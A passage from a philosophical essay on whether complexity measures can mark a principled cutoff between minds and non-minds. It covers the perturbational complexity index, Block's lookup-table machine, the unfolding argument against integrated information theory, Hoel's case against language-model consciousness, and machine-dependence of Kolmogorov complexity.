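It is also uncertain whether everyone classed as unconscious really was. In the 2013 study, sedated volunteers counted as unconscious when they stopped responding, though an unresponsive person can still be dreaming. Asking people afterwards is better, but someone who reports nothing may have had an experience and forgotten it, and midazolam is known to impair memory. If some of the "unconscious" volunteers were conscious, the true boundary is lower than 0.31. *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* (2025) addresses this problem by repeatedly waking volunteers from propofol sedation to test whether such measures can detect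 dreaming. Its premise is that there is not yet an established way to measure a person's state of consciousness objectively.

### Patients who could not answer

Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cutoff to 81 patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 in a minimally conscious state, 36 scored above it. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, used the same cutoff on a separate group of patients, and 11 of 12 in a minimally conscious state scored above it, bringing the combined total to 47 of 50.

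The three who scored too low had shown signs of awareness at the bedside. A low score is strong evidence that a patient isn't conscious, but it isn't proof, so withdrawing care because of the score alone would be a mistake.

Results from patients in a vegetative state are harder to interpret. Nine of 43 in the first study and four of 11 in the second scored above the cutoff. Either the index was wrong about these 13 people, or they had some capacity for consciousness that they couldn't express. Casarotto and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Lutkenhoff reports that the technique separates unresponsive patients into groups with different outcomes, and those with high scores seem more likely to regain consciousness. This supports the index, although a brain can be in good enough condition to recover without being conscious at the time of the test.

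Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues (2026), in *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit*, used the method on a patient in the acute stage of a brain injury, whereas earlier studies had mostly examined later stages. Other assessments had suggested a vegetative state, but the patient's response to the pulse suggested signs of consciousness that those assessments had missed. This was a single case, intended to show that the test is feasible in intensive care.

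Other recent work supports the general pattern but doesn't test the 0.31 cutoff. *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (2025) broke down responses to the pulse into their main components. Responses in patients with disorders of consciousness had fewer effective dimensions than those in healthy people, and most of the activity came early. That fits the 2013 results, in which the complexity of a waking brain's response kept growing after about 100 milliseconds while an unconscious brain's levelled off.

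The equipment needed to deliver the pulse is a practical obstacle. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) used a large computer model of the brain to argue that the conditions that produce complex responses to a pulse also produce complex spontaneous activity. With suitable measures, recordings of undisturbed brains could also distinguish wakefulness from anaesthesia. If this holds up in patients, hospitals might not need the pulse, though they would need a new cutoff for spontaneous activity.

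The index also needs testing with more drugs. *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)*, a 2025 trial protocol, notes that nobody knows how repeated sedation with dexmedetomidine affects the complexity of responses across the cortex. In the only earlier human study it cites, the sedative increased responses to frontal stimulation and left responses to parietal stimulation unchanged. *Consciousness and complexity*, a 2021 review, found that complexity was higher whenever consciousness was present, including in dreams, in hallucinations and under the anaesthetic ketamine, which can leave people conscious but cut off from the world.

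### Animals, cultured tissue and programs

So far, the cutoff has sorted states of human brains, using reference cases classified by people's own reports. Like a fever threshold, it relies on comparison with a known condition in the same kind of body, so it may not apply to other kinds. For example, a temperature that indicates a fever in a person is normal in a bird.

To use the index on an animal, we would first have to decide what to measure, because the 300-millisecond window, the coil and the map of points all suit a human head. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026), which uses scores collected by earlier studies, describes a version for animal models that stimulates and records from inside the brain. Scores from a small set of electrodes aren't automatically on the same scale as scores from a map of the human cortex, so the 0.31 cutoff doesn't carry over. We could set a new cutoff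 by comparing awake and anaesthetised animals of the same species. With it we could identify when a rat is in its waking state, but to treat it as a cutoff for consciousness, we would have to assume that a waking rat is conscious. That assumption is reasonable for a rat, whose brain and sleep resemble ours, but much less secure for an octopus or a bee.

A sheet of neurons grown in a dish can also respond to a pulse, but it has never been awake in the ordinary sense, and nobody knows of a condition in which it is definitely conscious. A rise in its score after a drug would show that its neurons were interacting in more varied ways. That would tell us about experience only if we already knew that such interactions produce experience in tissue with no body or senses, and we can't learn that from the human data.

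Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tried a similar measure on small software agents that moved around a simulated room and had to remember cues. One type had a "global workspace", a shared memory with four slots whose contents went to the part that chose actions. Phua injected a burst of noise into the agent's memory, recorded what followed as ones and zeros, and compressed the record. The size of the compressed file was the score.

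The workspace lowered the score, contrary to what one would expect if more integrated systems scored higher. Phua suggests that when everything depends on one small shared memory, the activity becomes more repetitive and so easier to compress. Because noise and failure could inflate the score, Phua also compared each agent's correct and incorrect trials. Phua says that none of the agents is conscious and warns against simply transferring such measures from brains to engineered systems.

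Phua's result shows that a low score can have a different cause in a program than in a patient. In unresponsive patients with low scores, neurons near the pulse briefly fall silent, as they do in deep sleep, and this breaks the chain of effects. The agents' scores fell because of how Phua had wired their memory. The result doesn't show that the index would miss a conscious program, since none of the agents was conscious. Phua's score also can't be compared with the 0.31 cutoff, because it is a file size and isn't averaged over repeated pulses.

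Programs that few people would call conscious can probably also score high. Rule 30, for example, is a cellular automaton whose output looks random. If we run a row of its cells twice from the same starting state, but flip one cell in the second run, the differences between the runs spread along the row in a pattern that Lempel-Ziv compression can hardly shorten. Averaging over repeated trials removes none of these differences, because the program is deterministic and responds the same way every time. The row would very likely score above the 0.31 cutoff.

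A defender can fairly answer that nobody designed the index for rows of cells. To adapt it to programs, we would have to decide which variables count as the parts, how large a disturbance to make and how long to wait, and each choice could change the score. We would also need some programs whose state we already knew, just as Casarotto and colleagues used people who could describe their own. A program's statement that it is conscious wouldn't establish its state, because a program can print that sentence whether or not it has any experience. Nearly everyone would agree that a program is unconscious when it isn't running, but it can't respond to a pulse then, so it would give us no score to calibrate against.

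## Programs that behave alike but are built differently

Two programs can print the same sentences through entirely different computations. A lookup table is the extreme case, since it computes almost nothing. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a giant lookup table to argue that a machine could converse sensibly on any subject and still have no intelligence.

### Block's machine

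Block developed the view he was attacking from Turing's imitation game, and he made it as strong as he could. On this view, intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks. By intelligence he meant thought or reason, which a dull person has too. Because the view refers to a capacity, it covers someone who is paralysed or who prefers to look stupid. Block also left out the human judge, because judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and "everybody", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

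Block then imagines every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. A large team of programmers keeps each string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. They might choose the machine's personality by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Another version of the machine stores a tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

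The machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that no capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

Block says that a table of replies would be just as unintelligent if nobody had written it and it had come together by cosmic accident, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. He thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, and wishes he could say more about what that is. A complexity measure might supply that account, if it gave a low score to the table and a high one to the mind that the table imitates.

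One reply to Block's *Behaviorism and psychologism* is that the machine lacks intelligence, but that we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processing. Anyone who gives this reply has to find a fault in the machine's behaviour that an hour of questions would not expose, since the programmers kept only sensible conversations.

### How big the table would be

A table with an entry for every possible input of n bits has 2ⁿ entries. For n = 266 that is about 1.2 × 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. At eight bits per character, 266 bits is about 33 characters, the length of "Do you remember your first school". Each additional character multiplies the table's size by 256.

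Most strings of 33 characters are gibberish, so Block counts only sentences that make sense. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and Block assumes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful. An hour's conversation has perhaps 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The tree only has to branch at the judge's 50 sentences, so it has fewer branches, about 10⁷⁵⁰. By the judge's sixth sentence, it would already have more branches than the universe has atoms.

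This doesn't trouble Block. He is refuting a claim about what intelligence is, and for that the machine only has to be logically possible.

### The table under each measure

Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes a mind from a lookup table that gives the same replies, since a short loop around the mind's program can print the table. The table's complexity can even be lower than the program's, because the table records only replies and omits anything in the program that never affects them.

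Block's own table could have a far higher K. If the programmers often found two equally good replies and tossed a coin to choose between them, each toss would add about one bit to K, because no short program could reproduce the results. A tree with 10⁷⁵⁰ branches could then have a K of around 10⁷⁵⁰ bits. K would rank the table far above every brain because of choices that made no difference to the quality of the conversation.

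Effective complexity leaves out the coin tosses, but the rest of the table has the same regularities as the program that could generate it. If we accept only models that preserve what an object does, the table and the program get about the same score, since they do the same thing. If we accept any model and allow unlimited time, both score close to zero, like everything else a short program can produce.

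The table can even have greater logical depth than the mind. Suppose the mind's program takes 10¹⁷ steps to work out a reply, and there is no shortcut. Filling in the table's 10⁸⁰ entries then takes about 10⁹⁷ steps, or fewer if entries that begin the same way share some of the work. A person who gave a million replies in a lifetime would have used only 10²³ steps. Using the finished table takes very little computation by comparison, because the machine follows one branch and copies out one reply.

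Two cruder measures do distinguish the lookup table, the length of the program as actually written and the number of steps it takes to reply. We need both because the table is the faster program. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) compares a huge lookup table to cheating, since the code already contains all the computation and only has to match each question to its answer.

People use small tables too. A child who multiplies 771 by 81 recalls memorised products of single digits and combines them by a rule. She knows at most 100 of these, whereas a table of every three-digit number times every two-digit number would have 81,000 entries.

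### Growth with the length of the conversation

The gap between the child's method and the full table widens as the numbers get longer. For two ten-digit numbers, the child's method takes 100 single-digit multiplications, while the full table has about 10²⁰ entries. For two twenty-digit numbers, the figures are 400 and about 10⁴⁰. The child's work grows polynomially, with the square of the number of digits. The table grows exponentially, because each extra digit multiplies its size by a fixed factor.

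*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) applies this distinction to conversation. It discusses the older debate over John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a program could pass Turing's test without understanding anything. Many critics replied that Searle encourages us to picture something crude, like a giant lookup table. They said a compact, efficient program would be different, because we could explain its compactness only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts, learns and reasons.

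Taken literally, this answer makes growth rate a test for minds. A program whose size and running time grew only polynomially with the length of the conversation would be sentient for that reason, while a table that gave exactly the same replies but grew exponentially would not be sentient. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but is "reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter".

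He uses the distinction to make a more modest claim, that anyone who says no computer could pass the Turing test must argue that passing it takes an impossible amount of time or memory. He assumes that one person needs at most 10²⁰ bits of conversation to be convinced that another is conscious. A table of every such conversation could never fit in the universe, but it is finite, so a computer with enough memory could use it to pass. In later slides, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019), he lists not being a giant lookup table among the possible necessary conditions for consciousness.

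Growth rate has a clear advantage over measures that give an object a single number, such as logical depth, because it depends less on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine can shift a cutoff on logical depth enormously, but switching between ordinary computers doesn't turn polynomial growth into exponential growth.

Slow growth alone is not sufficient, since a program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't grow at all, so the proposal has to be that slow growth and good conversation are sufficient together. Block has a counterexample to this too. He imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Its work grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation, because it solves the same equations over and over. Block thinks it arguably isn't intelligent, since it calculates particle paths to mimic someone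 doing philosophy and does no philosophy itself. He admits his argument is incomplete. The example is also much less persuasive than the table, because anyone who thinks a computer could have a mind would probably consider a complete simulation of a person the best candidate.

### Every conversation is finite

A more basic difficulty with the growth-rate test is that a growth rate is defined over an endless series of longer and longer tasks. Any actual conversation has one length, at which a machine has a size and a running time but no growth rate.

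The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion. Block asked whether a machine has to avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it for long enough. If postponing it is enough, some variant of Block's table might count as intelligent. If the machine has to avoid it, people may not count as intelligent either, because our brains might also use methods that would explode in a long enough conversation.

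Growth rate alone does not determine a program's size or running time, as two invented examples show. A program that grows by 1% with each sentence grows exponentially, but it is only 2.7 times its original size after 100 sentences, and about 10⁴³ times after 10,000. A running time equal to the twentieth power of the number of sentences grows only polynomially, but it amounts to 10⁴⁰ steps for a conversation of 100 sentences.

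A defender could say that people would go on conversing forever if we set aside death, boredom and limited memory, whereas any lookup table covers only conversations up to some fixed length. Block accepts this, but he points out that setting those things aside means separating a person's language processing from her memory and motives. The defender is then describing her inner workings, which is what Block wanted. Aaronson isn't sure it makes sense to extend Turing's test to conversations of unlimited length, since people can only converse for so long.

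Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, argues from physics rather than growth rates. He calculates how long a conversation a lookup table could sustain, given the age of the universe and the time signals take to travel. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the limit at a few seconds.

The speed of light limits the size of a lookup table that must reply quickly. To reply within a second, a machine can't use entries stored more than half a light-second away, or about 150,000 kilometres. A ball of that radius, as dense as the Earth, would have roughly 10⁵⁴ atoms. With one entry per atom, it could store replies to every input of about 180 bits, or 22 characters.

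Shieber's result means that Turing's test can still provide evidence of intelligence. If something converses well for an hour, we can be sure that it isn't a plain lookup table. The result doesn't refute Block, whose argument requires only that such a table be logically possible. Block also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head. He also proposed a hybrid with a smaller tree and a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's, which would do no better than an ordinary person who is bored and distracted. But the tricks would have to shrink 10⁷⁵⁰ branches to something that fits in a room, and a method that could do that while keeping the replies sensible might well count as intelligence.

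One can also doubt that the table is mindless. Suppose a program is a mind, and an engineer speeds it up by storing its answer to one common question. Few people would say that this destroys the mind. The engineer can automatically do the same for each remaining question, until the program is a table that stores every answer and computes nothing. If the first program had thoughts, it is hard to say which step removed them.

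The best answer seems to be that each step moves some thinking to an earlier time. To fill in the table, the engineer has to run the original program on every possible conversation, and any thinking happens then. Talking to the finished table is more like playing a recording. This explains why the table can seem both intelligent and empty, but it doesn't apply to Block's accidental table, which came about without any thinking.

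### Unfolding a network

Integrated information (Φ) depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on its output, so it seems well suited to this problem. In a simple lookup table, signals run only from the question to the stored entry to the reply, so the table as a whole has a Φ of zero, as Block would want. But Φ is also zero for some systems that do far more than look things up.

In a recurrent network, signals can travel in loops, as they do in a brain, while in a feed-forward network they only move forward from layer to layer. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, explains how to convert a recurrent network into a feed-forward one. We copy every unit for each time step and connect each step's copies to the next step's. If the recurrent network ran for ten steps, the feed-forward network does the same computation in ten layers.

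The two bits A and B swap values at every step, and the 2022 formula gives the pair a φₛ of 2. Unfolding three steps takes eight bits in four layers, with each bit passing its value to the other position in the next layer. The final layer holds exactly what the original pair would hold after three steps, yet the eight bits as a whole score zero. A cut may block signals in one direction only, and no signals run from a later layer to an earlier one, so a cut that blocks that direction removes nothing.

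*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) states that a feed-forward system with zero Φ can perfectly reproduce the behaviour of any conscious system that has feedback and a positive Φ. An engineer could also do the reverse and add feedback to a system without changing its behaviour.

Unfolding a network takes far fewer parts than tabulating its behavior. If a network has 10¹⁴ connections, about as many as a brain, and updates 1,000 times a second, unfolding it for an hour-long conversation takes about 3.6 × 10²⁰ connections. That is far beyond present engineering, and *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) points out that some recurrent networks can't realistically be unrolled at all. But 3.6 × 10²⁰ is tiny next to the lookup table's 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, and it only doubles if the conversation lasts two hours. The growth-rate test therefore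 groups the unfolded network with the brain, while Φ groups it with the lookup table.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, used this to object to every theory that identifies consciousness with a causal structure. Scientists learn what people experience from what they say and do, and a recurrent system and its unfolded, feedforward equivalent say and do the same things. If we take their reports as evidence of experience, the evidence is equally good for both, and a theory that implies the feedforward system is unconscious is wrong. If we don't, no experiment can support the theory's claim that the two differ. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are "either false or outside the realm of science".

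### What the theory's defenders reply

The unfolding argument depends most on the premise that only behaviour can count as evidence. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post on one published defence against it, describes how the defenders reject this premise. They think it is fair to use what we know about a person's brain when we compare the person with a black box. We have good reason to think that people are conscious, and we know that their brains are full of loops, so we may give their reports more credit than the same words from a machine built differently.

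Block did something similar when he looked inside his machine instead of taking its words at face value. Anyone who agrees with him that the lookup table isn't intelligent has already accepted that behaviour isn't the only evidence. The unfolded network is a harder case because it does all the work that a mind would do, step by step and in the same order, whereas the table skips that work. The network differs from a brain only in using each part once instead of repeatedly.

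Defenders of integrated information theory think this matters. They hold that an experience exists for the system that has it, so the system must act on itself, and a network whose signals only move forward never does. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) expresses the idea by describing consciousness as "being" rather than "doing". The argument will persuade only those who accept that a system must act on itself for an experience to exist for it.

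Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that the defence undermines itself. They argue that if consciousness can be present or absent without changing what a system does, it has no causal power and we can't trust reports of it. But the theory takes its five properties of experience from such reports, so anyone who accepts the theory has to give up its starting point.

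This goes a little too far. The spring in a clock moves the hands, although a battery could move them too. Loops in a person's brain might likewise produce her reports, even though another mechanism could have produced the same words. Still, the unfolded twin would also describe its experience as unified and definite, and would be just as sure of it. A person who argues for the theory from her own experience has to explain why she can rely on that certainty when her twin can't.

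The problem extends beyond theories about causal structure. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, describes how he and Johannes Kleiner generalised it in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) to any swap of one system for another that leaves behaviour unchanged. A theory based on how a program works faces the same objection, because a different program can always compute the same replies.

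### A brain simulated on a computer

Tononi and Koch also apply integrated information theory to ordinary computers. They hold that a computer that behaved like a person would experience next to nothing, even if it simulated every neuron. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes this as a particularly strong rejection of functionalism, the view that mental states depend on the role they play and not on what realises them. Hoel cites a 2024 paper by Graham Findlay and colleagues for the claim that even a simulated brain wouldn't be conscious.

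The theory applies to physical parts, but a simulated neuron is a few numbers in memory, which the processor reads and updates in turn. Although the neurons being simulated act on one another, the memory cells that represent them mostly keep their own values and don't interact directly. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, the machine would probably break up into many small parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it was running.

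The theory doesn't require living tissue. A silicon brain would be conscious if its parts affected one another in much the same way as neurons do. The same program could therefore have an experience on one kind of chip and none on another, although its users would notice no difference. Φ can't serve as a threshold between minds and mere programs, because the theory doesn't assign scores to programs.

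The theory's conclusion that large computers have little or no consciousness is inferred from how they are built, since nobody can calculate Φ for a real processor. The conclusion also seems odd because, according to the same theory, a large enough grid of slightly unreliable logic gates would be more conscious than a computer that could converse like a person.

### Language models between the table and the brain

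A large language model is a network trained to predict the next token of a text. Most current models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers. Hoel cites a 2025 preprint for the claim that transformers are feed-forward and have zero integrated information.

That is correct for the calculation of a single token. But when a model writes a reply, each token it produces becomes input for the next, which creates a loop. The loop carries little information, only about 17 bits per token if there are 100,000 possible tokens. According to the theory, the loop hardly matters, because consciousness depends on the physical chips rather than on the abstract network.

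Hoel uses the lookup table to argue that no acceptable theory of consciousness could imply that today's deployed language models are conscious. His argument doesn't rely on integrated information theory, which he thinks the unfolding argument refutes. A theory predicts consciousness from a system's inner workings, and researchers test the prediction against behaviour. If the theory makes different predictions for systems that behave identically, Hoel counts it as falsified. If its predictions depend on behaviour alone, the test can never contradict them, and he calls the theory trivial.

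He then connects the language model to a table in two steps. A network with a single, wide enough layer of hidden units can imitate the language model as closely as we like, and a lookup table can replace that network. The table has almost no inner workings, so it could qualify as conscious under a theory only because of its replies, which would make the theory trivial. If the language model qualifies under a theory but the table does not, the theory gives different results for identical behaviour, so it is false.

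Complexity measures come into the second step. The single-layer network is a lookup table when it has one hidden unit for every possible input. A narrower network that gives the same replies differs from the table only in being more compressed. The table is the least compressed way to produce the replies, and the shortest program that produces them is the most compressed. Hoel argues that no theory of consciousness can rest on compression, since it can vary while the replies stay the same. If he is right, the growth-rate test fails too, because programs pass it by being compressed.

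Hoel's argument depends on the same premise as Doerig and colleagues' argument, that identical behaviour is identical evidence. Defenders of the growth-rate test can reject this premise for the reason Block gave. Finding out that a machine only looks up its answers is evidence that should change our opinion of the machine, even if its replies stay the same. To reach his conclusion without the premise, Hoel would need an independent reason to think that nothing in a language model's processing matters.

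Hoel thinks this argument doesn't apply to people, because they never stop learning. A table could store a person's replies, but it would always give the same answer to the same input. A person changes with every experience, so the table is not a true substitute. He cites a 2025 result by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a fixed feed-forward network can't stand in for a recurrent network whose connections keep changing. He proposes that consciousness requires continual learning, which deployed models lack because their weights stay fixed.

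A deployed model and Block's table both adapt within a conversation, because each takes the whole exchange so far as input. Hoel replies that this record is an external memory, fed in again at every turn, whereas people carry the past in their brains. The difference in where memory is kept is real, but the other speaker can't observe it. Hoel also argues that a theory based on learning isn't trivial, because two systems can behave identically while only one of them is changing inside. This looks very much like the mismatch he counts against other theories. He could answer that the internal change would show up in later behaviour, so longer tests would tell the two systems apart.

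Hoel grants that he hasn't ruled out every substitute for a system that learns. He presents continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and he leaves open whether a model might be conscious during training.

He places language models close to tables because he thinks few kinds of property separate them. But they differ enormously in size. A table of replies to every text of 1,000 tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens, would have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights needs 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The model's weights don't grow as the conversation gets longer. In a standard transformer, the amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the length, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. The growth-rate test therefore puts language models on the same side as brains. This is weak evidence about whether they feel anything,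 because the test was a reply to Searle about understanding, and a system might reason well without having any experience.

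## Whether any cutoff is principled or arbitrary

Many countries let people vote from the age of 18, though a person's judgement doesn't suddenly change on that birthday. Legislators needed a number, and 17 or 19 would have worked almost as well. A cutoff like this is *conventional*, meaning that people choose it to serve a purpose. It can serve that purpose badly, but no fact makes it correct or incorrect.

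Researchers calibrated the 0.31 cutoff on the perturbational complexity index using people who could say whether they had been conscious. The cutoff can still be wrong, and a person who scored 0.2 and afterwards described what she had experienced during the test would count against it. But the calibration gives us no reason to apply the cutoff to systems unlike those people.

A *principled* cutoff marks a place where something changes in kind. Water's freezing point is principled because water molecules lock into a lattice when cooled past it. The number is 0, 32 or 273.15, depending on the scale, but the lattice forms at the same temperature. We could learn much about octopuses or computer programs only from a principled threshold for minds, because we have no agreed set of cases to calibrate a threshold on.

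### The choice of universal machine

Switching to another universal machine can move one object a long way and leave the rest almost where they were, which a change of temperature scale never does. This gives an argument against any principled cutoff on Kolmogorov complexity (K):

1. Whether something is a mind doesn't depend on which universal machine somebody uses to measure it.
2. For any object and any cutoff on K, one universal machine puts the object below the cutoff and another puts it above.
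3. Nothing picks out one universal machine as the correct one.
4. So no fixed cutoff on K is the boundary between minds and non-minds.

Few people would deny the first premise. An invented pair of machines proves the second. Suppose the cutoff is 10¹⁰ bits, and b is a record of a brain's state whose K is 10¹² bits on an ordinary universal machine U. Machine A reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, A prints b and stops. If it is 1, A runs the rest of the program as U would. A is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit added at the start, and on A the K of b is 1 bit.

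Machine B accepts only programs that begin with 10¹⁰ zeros, and runs whatever follows on U. It is also universal, but on B every string has a K above 10¹⁰, even a row of a million zeros. We could build any object into A in place of the brain record, so choosing between A and B can put any object on either side of the cutoff. A single machine can do both if it prints the brain record b when the first bit is 0 and otherwise requires the 10¹⁰ zeros. On that machine the brain falls below the cutoff and everything else is above it. The invariance theorem still holds, but the constant it allows is now as large as the values of K themselves.

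The third premise is the most open to attack, because A and B are obviously rigged. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to make that judgement mathematically precise. His example is a machine like A with a million coin tosses built in. The rigged machine can imitate an ordinary one with a single extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the rigged one. He thought that unnatural machines might in general be the ones that are hard to imitate.

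He imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. Once it has read a bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so each bit is a step from one machine to another. He followed only the steps that lead to universal machines. If a long random walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, that share would measure how natural the machine is. We could then average an object's score over all machines, giving more weight to the more natural ones.

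Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed an endless line of universal machines in which the chance of moving on to the next is 1/2 from the first machine, 3/4 from the second, 7/8 from the third, and so on. The product of these chances is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches the first machine has at least that chance of going down the line forever.

Some smaller collections of machines do have settled shares, but somebody has to choose the collection. Müller showed that no choice is unique, because relabelling the outputs of all the machines by any computable rule gives another collection that works just as well. He compares this to describing a box of gas, where a file can list either the positions of the particles or their velocities first. The same freedom lets us pick a code for brain states in which one particular person's state is a row of zeros. Müller concludes that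 every attempt to remove the dependence must fail, because any method will face this freedom to rename things. His argument is persuasive, but he didn't prove it as a theorem about all possible methods.

### A score for intelligent agents

The choice of machine also affects a measure that its inventors did intend for minds, at least in the sense of intelligent agents. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Yampolskiy, who defines a mind as an instantiated intelligence, refers to Legg's work for what intelligence is, so a cutoff on this score would be an obvious way to make his definition exact. The score of an agent π is

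Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over every computable environment ν, and V, between 0 and 1, is the reward the agent can expect there. Simple environments count most. The highest scorer is AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the score depends on the universal machine used to define K. In one of their environments, the agent's first action sends it either to a heaven, with full reward forever, or to a hell, with none. The weights can be chosen so that this environment gets 99.9% of the total. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. We would hope to find a wide gap like this at a principled boundary, but this one comes entirely from the choice of weights.

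Leike and Hutter also prove that an AIXI built for one machine can score almost as low as possible on another, and that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For the second result, they give most of the weight to a world that punishes the agent forever once it departs from a chosen policy, in this case doing nothing.

Requiring that the machine and some ordinary reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program does little to exclude such cases. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that favours doing nothing to within one part in a thousand can imitate the ordinary machine with about 10 extra bits. To imitate the first machine, the ordinary machine needs only a short description of the policy and a few other short items. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement merely moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

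*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a K of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments have a higher K. The choice of machine matters most for these low-K environments, because a program that translates between two ordinary programming languages is far longer than 100 bits.

### How much the machine argument proves

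For large objects, the argument is less damaging than these examples suggest. Suppose we allow only programming languages that people actually use, and that a program of 100,000 bits is enough to translate any of them into any other. With a cutoff of 10¹⁰ bits, the choice of language then matters only for objects whose complexity is within 0.001% of the cutoff. The argument rules out an exact cutoff but not a slightly blurred one, and a blur that small would rarely affect a real case. A defender of the blurred cutoff would still have to explain why languages that suit human programmers should determine which things are minds.

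A cutoff on logical depth depends much more on the choice of machine, because changing the machine can raise a running time to a power. Ay and colleagues avoid most of this problem by fixing a two-tape Turing machine that can simulate t steps of any machine with more tapes in about t × log₂ t steps. For a cutoff of 10²⁰ steps, the logarithm is about 66, so changing the machine shifts the cutoff by a factor of about 66 times a constant. That shift is tolerable, but the bound holds only for a family of similar machines.

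A rigged machine undermines depth as easily as it undermines K. Machine A prints the brain record directly from a one-bit program, so the record is shallow on A even if it is deep on U. Bennett claims that depth is roughly the same across machines, but only up to an additive constant in the confidence parameter, which is about 10¹² bits for A and U.

### One bit at a time

A second argument applies to any sharp line, whichever measure we use. It is a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap:

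1. A series of programs leads from a clear non-mind to a clear mind, and each program differs from the one before it by a single bit.
2. If there is a sharp line between minds and non-minds, two neighbours in the series are on opposite sides of it.
3. One bit is too small a difference to separate a mind from a non-mind.
4. So there is no sharp line.

The series exists. We can pad the shorter program until both have n bits, then change the bits that differ one at a time, which takes at most n steps. Each step changes K only slightly, because a program that prints the old string can print the new one if we add the position of the changed bit. By the standard inequalities that Ay and colleagues use, encoding the position takes at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits plus a constant. For a program of 10¹⁰ bits, this bound is about 43 bits plus the constant.

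The third premise is false as a general claim about programs, though. Changing one bit can turn a program's first instruction into "stop". If the program was a mind, it no longer is, yet its K has barely changed. Most strings in an arbitrary series would crash. The argument therefore needs a series in which every program works much like its neighbours. Such series seem to exist, since a neural network changes slightly with each training update and a foetal brain grows one connection at a time. It is hard to believe that any one of these steps creates a mind.

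We can construct an even worse series for a cutoff on K. Take a program that is clearly a mind, with a K 20 bits below the cutoff. Suppose it has a thousand bits of memory that it never reads, all set to zero. We replace these zeros with the results of coin tosses, one at a time. By the end, K has almost certainly risen by several hundred bits, so at some point it crossed the cutoff. The program did exactly the same things throughout. A supporter of the cutoff has to say that it became a mind because of coin tosses it never read.

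A small step can still cross a real boundary. In Turing's atomic pile, adding one more block of uranium, identical to the others, may be enough to pass the critical size. Disturbances that would have died away in the smaller pile then grow. The critical size is a principled cutoff because the pile's behavior changes there, as well as the amount of uranium. A principled cutoff for minds would need a similar change, and we know of none at 10¹⁰ bits of Kolmogorov complexity or 10²⁰ steps of logical depth.

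The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives another way to reject the third premise. He holds that even words like "heap" have exact boundaries, though we cannot know where they are. If he is right, "mind" has an exact boundary too. But on his view the way people use a word fixes its boundary, so the boundary of "mind" could be exact without marking a difference in kind.

### Universality

Neither argument defeats universality, the ability to run any program, as a principled cutoff. Whether a machine is universal doesn't depend on which other machine we use to check, and a single extra instruction can make an enormous difference to what a machine can do. Universality therefore marks a difference in kind between systems.

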